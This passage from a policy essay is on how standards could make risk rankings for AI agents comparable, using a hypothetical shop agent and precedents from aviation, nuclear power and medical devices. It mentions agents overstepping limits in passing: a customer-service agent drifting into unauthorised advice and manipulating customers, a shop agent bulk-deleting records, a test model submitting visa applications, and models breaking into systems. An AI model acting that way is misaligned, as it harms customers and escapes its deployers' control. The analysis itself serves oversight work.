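A general standard has to work for a hospital, a bank and a shop, whose risks have little in common. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) make a related argument that companies trying to build AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks should use several risk assessment techniques. They reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biology laboratories and selected ten, each with a different focus. Bow tie analysis, for example, maps the safeguards around a risk, while the Delphi technique collects experts' forecasts. A standard that prescribed only one technique would miss what the others can find.

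This is a good reason not to prescribe how teams look for risks, but a weaker reason to let them report their findings in different units. One team could draw a bow tie diagram of the false refunds in scenario A and another could ask experts, and both could give the result as failures per 10,000 tasks. A general standard could also set the reporting format and let each sector set its own scales. The European draft standard on risk management already allows other standards to require specific methods for particular systems.

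Scarce data are a more serious obstacle. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that assessors should not seek precise probabilities for new or rare events with little history. If a standard required a single figure for C, the bulk deletion, the shop would have to make one up, because its logs are consistent with anything from no deletions to one a month. But a standard could instead prescribe the broad probability bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use. Leaving the method open also keeps the data scarce, because companies that count failures in different ways cannot pool their counts.

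Agents also change quickly. Modulos' *Regulatory Challenges of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells compliance software, gives the example of a customer-service agent that starts by answering product questions, learns to offer unauthorised financial advice and ends up manipulating vulnerable customers, all without a change to its code. Modulos saw a milder change in its own compliance assistant, which drifted into giving advice on security and law. Fina's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework* argues that Article 9 of the EU AI Act assumes a defined purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses and a manageable range of harms. An agent that does whatever its user needs fits none of these assumptions.

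The Modulos example is somewhat exaggerated. The language model inside a deployed agent usually doesn't learn from its conversations, so the agent's behaviour changes mainly when its memory, tools, instructions or model version change. Annex III of the Act doesn't list financial advice as such, so the drift might not change the agent's legal class. But it would change the risks, and a fixed list of agent risks would soon be out of date. A fixed procedure is less affected, because a team can run it again on the changed agent.

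Fina wants more prescription. In the framework he describes, developers score each risk on four dimensions of agency: how independently the agent acts, how much effect it can have, how complex its goals are and how many kinds of task it can do. They average the four scores once before adding safeguards and again afterwards. In his example, the risk that users become emotionally attached to simulated characters falls from high to medium after measures such as limiting the depth of the relationship. Two teams using this framework would answer the same four questions. But those questions are about how agentic the system is, and a shop owner whose records were lost would care more about whether there was a backup.

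Drafting by consensus is probably another reason standards leave the ranking open. CEN-CENELEC report that their AI committee has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, from industry and small businesses to academics and campaign groups, and say they must balance speed against inclusiveness and consensus. Such a committee might drop a numerical limit because a company that finds it too strict and a campaign group that finds it too lax can both accept the word "appropriate". This is an inference about how committees behave, and CEN-CENELEC do not give it as a reason.

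Committees can agree on numbers. The American and German car industry bodies agreed on a priority for every combination of severity, likelihood and detection. OWASP's designers agreed that strong safeguards should multiply a flaw's score by 0.67, though they had little evidence for that value. Their choice shows the danger of settling a number by consensus before anyone has collected data. A committee may find it easier to agree on 20 test cases than on a limit, since a test case does not force anyone's product off the market.

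NIST leaves risk tolerance to organisations and to existing law, and the European draft leaves acceptable levels to providers. Both decisions reflect the view that acceptable risk is a political choice. That view seems right, since a technical committee, many of whose members work for the companies it would constrain, has no obvious authority to decide how many customers' addresses a shop may disclose. But if the committee sets no limit, the shop makes the decision instead of voters or their representatives. Before a parliament could set a limit on disclosures, companies would need to count them in the same way, and a standard could require that without setting the limit.

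Some campaigners reject the whole approach where rights are at stake. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the digital-rights group Access Now argued that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights instead of risks. If the agent refuses a customer a valid refund because of how she writes, she has suffered a wrong, and a large enough saving on false refunds should not cancel that out. A ranking method that converts every harm into euros cannot answer this objection. A veto or a separate list for rights violations avoids the conversion. The shop still has to count refusals for each group to know whether they are unequal, and if it finds two rights violations but has only one engineer, it has to decide which to address first.

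The last argument is that organisations can game a score once something depends on it, a risk NIST warns about for metrics. CERT/CC also objects that decimal scores suggest more precision than assessors achieve. Suppose a standard required action on every scenario above 3,500 euros a month. Scenario C has an expected cost of 4,000 euros a month, but the shop could split it into accidental deletions and deletions caused by an attacker, at 2,000 euros each. Both would fall below the threshold, so the shop could do nothing about either.

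Manipulating the ranking is easier, however, when a standard leaves the method open. The shop could split C and also choose its scales after seeing the results. The two teams with opposite rankings showed how much freedom that gives. If the rule is published, an outsider can at least see the split and add the halves together again. To address false precision, a standard could require an interval with every number.

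### What other fields needed

Airworthiness regulators in the United States and Europe set probability targets for the failure of aircraft systems, with stricter targets for failures that have worse effects. A "major" failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion.

Regulators based the last figure on past records, which suggested about one serious accident in a million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of aircraft systems, so regulators allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. The 100 was an admitted guess, but the target has worked as a common yardstick because every manufacturer uses it.

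The shop could use the same arithmetic. If its owners accepted one severe loss in ten years and assumed that ten scenarios could cause one, they could allow each scenario to occur once in 100 years. Scenario C, at about once in eight years, would occur about twelve times as often as allowed.

The shop can't copy aviation's evidence. Airlines count flight hours, investigators examine accidents, and manufacturers can test a valve or a sensor until it fails. Regulators can also refuse to certify a design. Even with this evidence, aviation does not assign a failure probability to software. Its software standard requires stricter development and checking where a failure would be worse. An agent's behaviour comes mostly from software that nobody can inspect line by line. Koessler and Schuett left out techniques originally developed for hardware reliability when they chose methods for AI, although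 such techniques supply much of aviation's precision.

Nuclear engineers faced a problem closer to C, since they had to estimate the frequency of an accident that had hardly ever happened. Probabilistic risk assessment gave them fault trees, event trees and a shared endpoint, which was damage to the reactor core. The US regulator uses a benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years.

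The early results were unreliable. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the 1975 US study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary the following year. Regulators relied heavily on such numbers only after analysts had gathered years of component records and gone through outside review. Anyone who proposes the method for agents should expect a similar period in which the figures are useful mainly for finding weak points.

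Even with that experience, the method is hard to apply to neural networks, which lack separable parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees are too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which depend on economic and political events as well as technical ones.

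The shop's problem is easier than either of those because the path to C includes ordinary software as well as the agent's model. The shop can analyse the database tool, permission check and backup system as the nuclear industry does, and treat the model as the one component whose failure rate it doesn't know.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, is the closest precedent for a standard that prescribes a process without setting limits on risk. It requires a manufacturer to write a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer then estimates each risk, compares it with the resulting criteria, adds safeguards, judges the overall residual risk, collects information after sale and keeps everything in one file. The manufacturer sets the acceptable levels itself, as it would under the European draft for AI.

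The risk management file matters in practice because, outside the standard, regulators or independent bodies can examine it for riskier devices and the law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. ISO 14971 did not make rankings reproducible, since two manufacturers can still choose different criteria, but it lets a reviewer find where they diverged.

When device makers don't know how often software will fail, they classify it under the related standard IEC 62304 by assuming it will fail and looking at how much harm could follow. Under that rule, the shop would start with C. The rule suits a device with a narrow purpose, where a team can list the possible harms, better than it suits an agent. An assessor who assumes every action of an agent can go wrong may end up with dozens of severe scenarios and no way to order them.

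### Requirements that leave the limit open

A standard could adopt seven requirements without deciding how much risk is acceptable. They differ mainly in who could introduce them and what they would cost.

| Requirement | Who could adopt it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Common scenario format | CEN-CENELEC or NIST | Rewriting existing lists of risks |
| Anchored scales | Sector regulators and trade bodies | Agreeing on units and levels |
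| Declared combining and decision rules | Certifiers | A few hours of managers' time |
| Reference cases | NIST or a group of certifiers | Writing cases and replacing them |
| Published agreement figures | Certifiers and insurers | A second assessor |
| Minimum log fields | CEN-CENELEC, or deployers through contracts | Storage and protection of personal data |
| Incident reports with task counts | Governments and insurers | Counting tasks and revealing volumes |

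A standard could specify a **scenario format** in which every entry has the same parts as the shop's description of scenario A, from the cause to the assumed safeguards. Teams might then leave out scenarios that don't fit the format, such as an attack that stays in the agent's memory until a later task. A free-text field for the full path would help, as would a required total for each type of harm, which would stay the same however finely a team split its scenarios.

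Standards could specify anchored scales, which define each level by a number or a concrete example. For likelihood, a standard could use failures per task and make each level ten times the one below. D, at 1 in 200 tasks, would then be one level above A and B, and three levels above C. Team 2's scale put all four at the same level. Impact levels are harder to define because a loss of 10,000 euros is trivial for a bank but serious for a small shop. Companies could report the loss both in euros and as a share of their annual revenue. Harms to customers need their own units, such as the number of people affected, or the scale will rank them by what they cost the company.

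A standard could require a company to write down how it combines its ratings and which results lead to action, and to file the document with its certifier before scoring anything. The company could still test several rules in private and declare the one whose result suited it best. To limit this, the standard could also require a second ranking by one common rule, such as expected loss, next to the company's own. Team 1's ranking of D, A, B, C and Team 2's ranking of C, B, A, D would each appear beside the common ranking of C, B, D, A. Neither team would have to follow the common ranking, but each would have to explain why it didn't.

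**Reference cases** are invented agents with complete files, which assessors everywhere would score by the same rules. If each case took 15 minutes, two assessors would need five hours each to score the same 20 cases. That is manageable, but 20 cases give a very rough kappa. With the level of agreement in the earlier example, narrowing the 95% interval to about 0.1 on either side would take roughly 280 cases, or 70 hours per assessor. Fourteen pairs from different organisations could share the work by scoring 20 different cases each. The pooled kappa would show how well people in general apply the method, but not how well any one pair does.

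Published cases lose their value once assessors have learned the answers, so somebody would have to keep writing new ones. If the cases come with official scores, assessors may also learn to reproduce the opinions of whoever wrote them. Some cases should therefore come from real deployments whose later losses are known but withheld from the assessors, to test whether the assessments are valid as well as whether assessors agree.

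A standard could require a company or certifier to publish how closely two assessors' scores matched, how many risk classes they used, and in how many pairs of scenarios one was rated above the other. The last figure would show if a certifier had rated everything Medium, which would produce perfect agreement but no ranking. A certifier could also raise agreement by choosing two assessors who trained together, so someone else should choose the second one.

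Audit firms tend to put independence first. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review. These proposals are sensible, and her warning about firms that review controls they helped to design is especially so. But none of these measures would show whether two qualified, independent assessors agree. The professionals who disagreed about the scope of software flaws had years of experience and no apparent stake in the answer.

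Desai also warns that if assurance costs too much for small developers, it will leave gaps in the market. A small developer could reasonably skip its own trial and use a method for which a larger body has already published agreement figures.

An agent's log should record at least the model version, each action with its time, the result of any permission check, the monitor's score and any harm discovered later. The provider has to build much of this logging into the agent, so a deployer with little bargaining power may need a standard that requires it. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Six months of the shop's logs would cover 60,000 tasks. Even if none of them contained a bulk deletion, the upper bound on the rate would be one deletion every two months, so the shop should keep its counts for longer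 than its full logs.

The counts contain no personal data, but the full logs may contain every customer's emails. A thief who obtained the logs would get more than scenario B allows for, so a badly protected log could add more risk than it helps to measure.

A standard could require incident reports to include the number of tasks the agent handled over the same period, so that readers could calculate a rate. Companies may object that this reveals how much business they do, but they could report to a body that publishes only combined figures, or round the count to the nearest power of ten. The standard would also need to define a task. If the shop counted each of five tool calls as a separate task, its disclosure rate would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 with no change in the agent's behavior. If the public saw only incident counts, the companies that looked hardest for failures would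 seem to have the most dangerous agents.

### Where someone could write them

In Europe, the next chance to add a scenario format and a set of reference cases may come after the first edition of the risk management standard. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC aimed to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026 and asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The risk management standard is now due in March 2027. If the draft skips its formal vote, the committee will start on the next version immediately after publication. The format and cases could go into that version, or into a separate guide that the committee could revise more often.

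A common scenario format would fit well in NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, which is still open for comment, though that would leave out D. Anchored scales would fit better with the severity scores that NIST has listed as future work. NIST can't require anyone to use them, but it has the laboratories and neutrality to run a trial with many assessors, which would be harder for a company that sells certificates.

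#### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the fastest timetable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.

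The companies set dates for these commitments on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

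The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the content of the minimum standards is also unsettled. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are to monitor whether models stay aligned "around critical areas". The Chinese news report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026) notes that nobody has fully defined those areas.

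Desai points out that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments that differ greatly in rigour, because the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what counts as independence. Even if both hired excellent auditors, one company might rank unauthorised access to outside systems first and the other might rank it fifth, and a government official reading the two reports could not tell whether the models differed or only the methods.

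By the end of January, the companies could realistically adopt a shared scenario format and declare their rules, since neither requires new data. Reference cases would take longer. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could write the cases at those meetings. But they also have a reason not to write them, since common cases would make the companies easier to compare with one another.

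The accord remains voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord would do little for the shop directly, because it applies to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models and is not aimed at problems like wrongly refused refunds. But if a provider's reports gave failure rates per task, its customers could use those rates.

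The administration's AI task force may also affect incident data. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Speed matters more than statistics in an early warning, so a company shouldn't delay one to count tasks. It could send the count later, perhaps every quarter.

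#### Bills before Congress

A law could make any of these requirements compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, a news outlet, describes three major proposals before the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

How much a shared method would matter depends on the details of each bill. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so two examiners who ranked the same risks differently could reach opposite decisions about a release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Before starting work, these evaluators could score the same reference cases to show how far their judgements differed.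 Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so common methods would probably depend on the guidance the regulator published.

Congress would do better to tell the regulator to develop and test a method than to write the scales into the act, because a scale that proves too coarse is much easier to fix in guidance than in a statute.

#### AIUC-1 and insurance

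Certifiers and insurers can act without waiting for either. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, launched a joint certification that they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai describes it as combining SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of agents that certifiers repeat every quarter. Companies are already using AIUC-1. In November, the accounting-software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

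Assessors could conveniently score fresh reference cases during quarterly tests, and the certifier could publish the results for all its clients together. But a certifier earns money from companies that pass, so it may hesitate to publish evidence that its assessors disagree.

Insurers could supply what the shop lacks most, enough data to check its estimates, by pooling records from many customers. They also have a motive to estimate risks accurately, since they lose money if they guess too low. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, a governance adviser's post on AIUC's latest funding, argues that an underwriter who puts a price on failures disciplines companies faster than any framework, so that "the premium becomes the audit". If an insurer covered 1,000 shops like this one, their agents would handle 10 million tasks a month. At the shop's estimated rate, the insurer would expect about ten bulk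 deletions a month and could check the estimate almost at once, whereas the shop would need decades.

However, a premium is a poor substitute for a ranking because it is one price for the whole agent. The shop would learn the combined cost of its risks but not which to fix first, unless the insurer also published the rates behind the price. If the 1,000 shops all used the same provider, one faulty update could cause hundreds of deletions in a week, and an insurer that feared this might exclude C from the policy. The insurer would also have little reason to study D, because a customer who gives up on a 40-euro refund makes no claim against the shop, so the loss never appears in the insurer's records.
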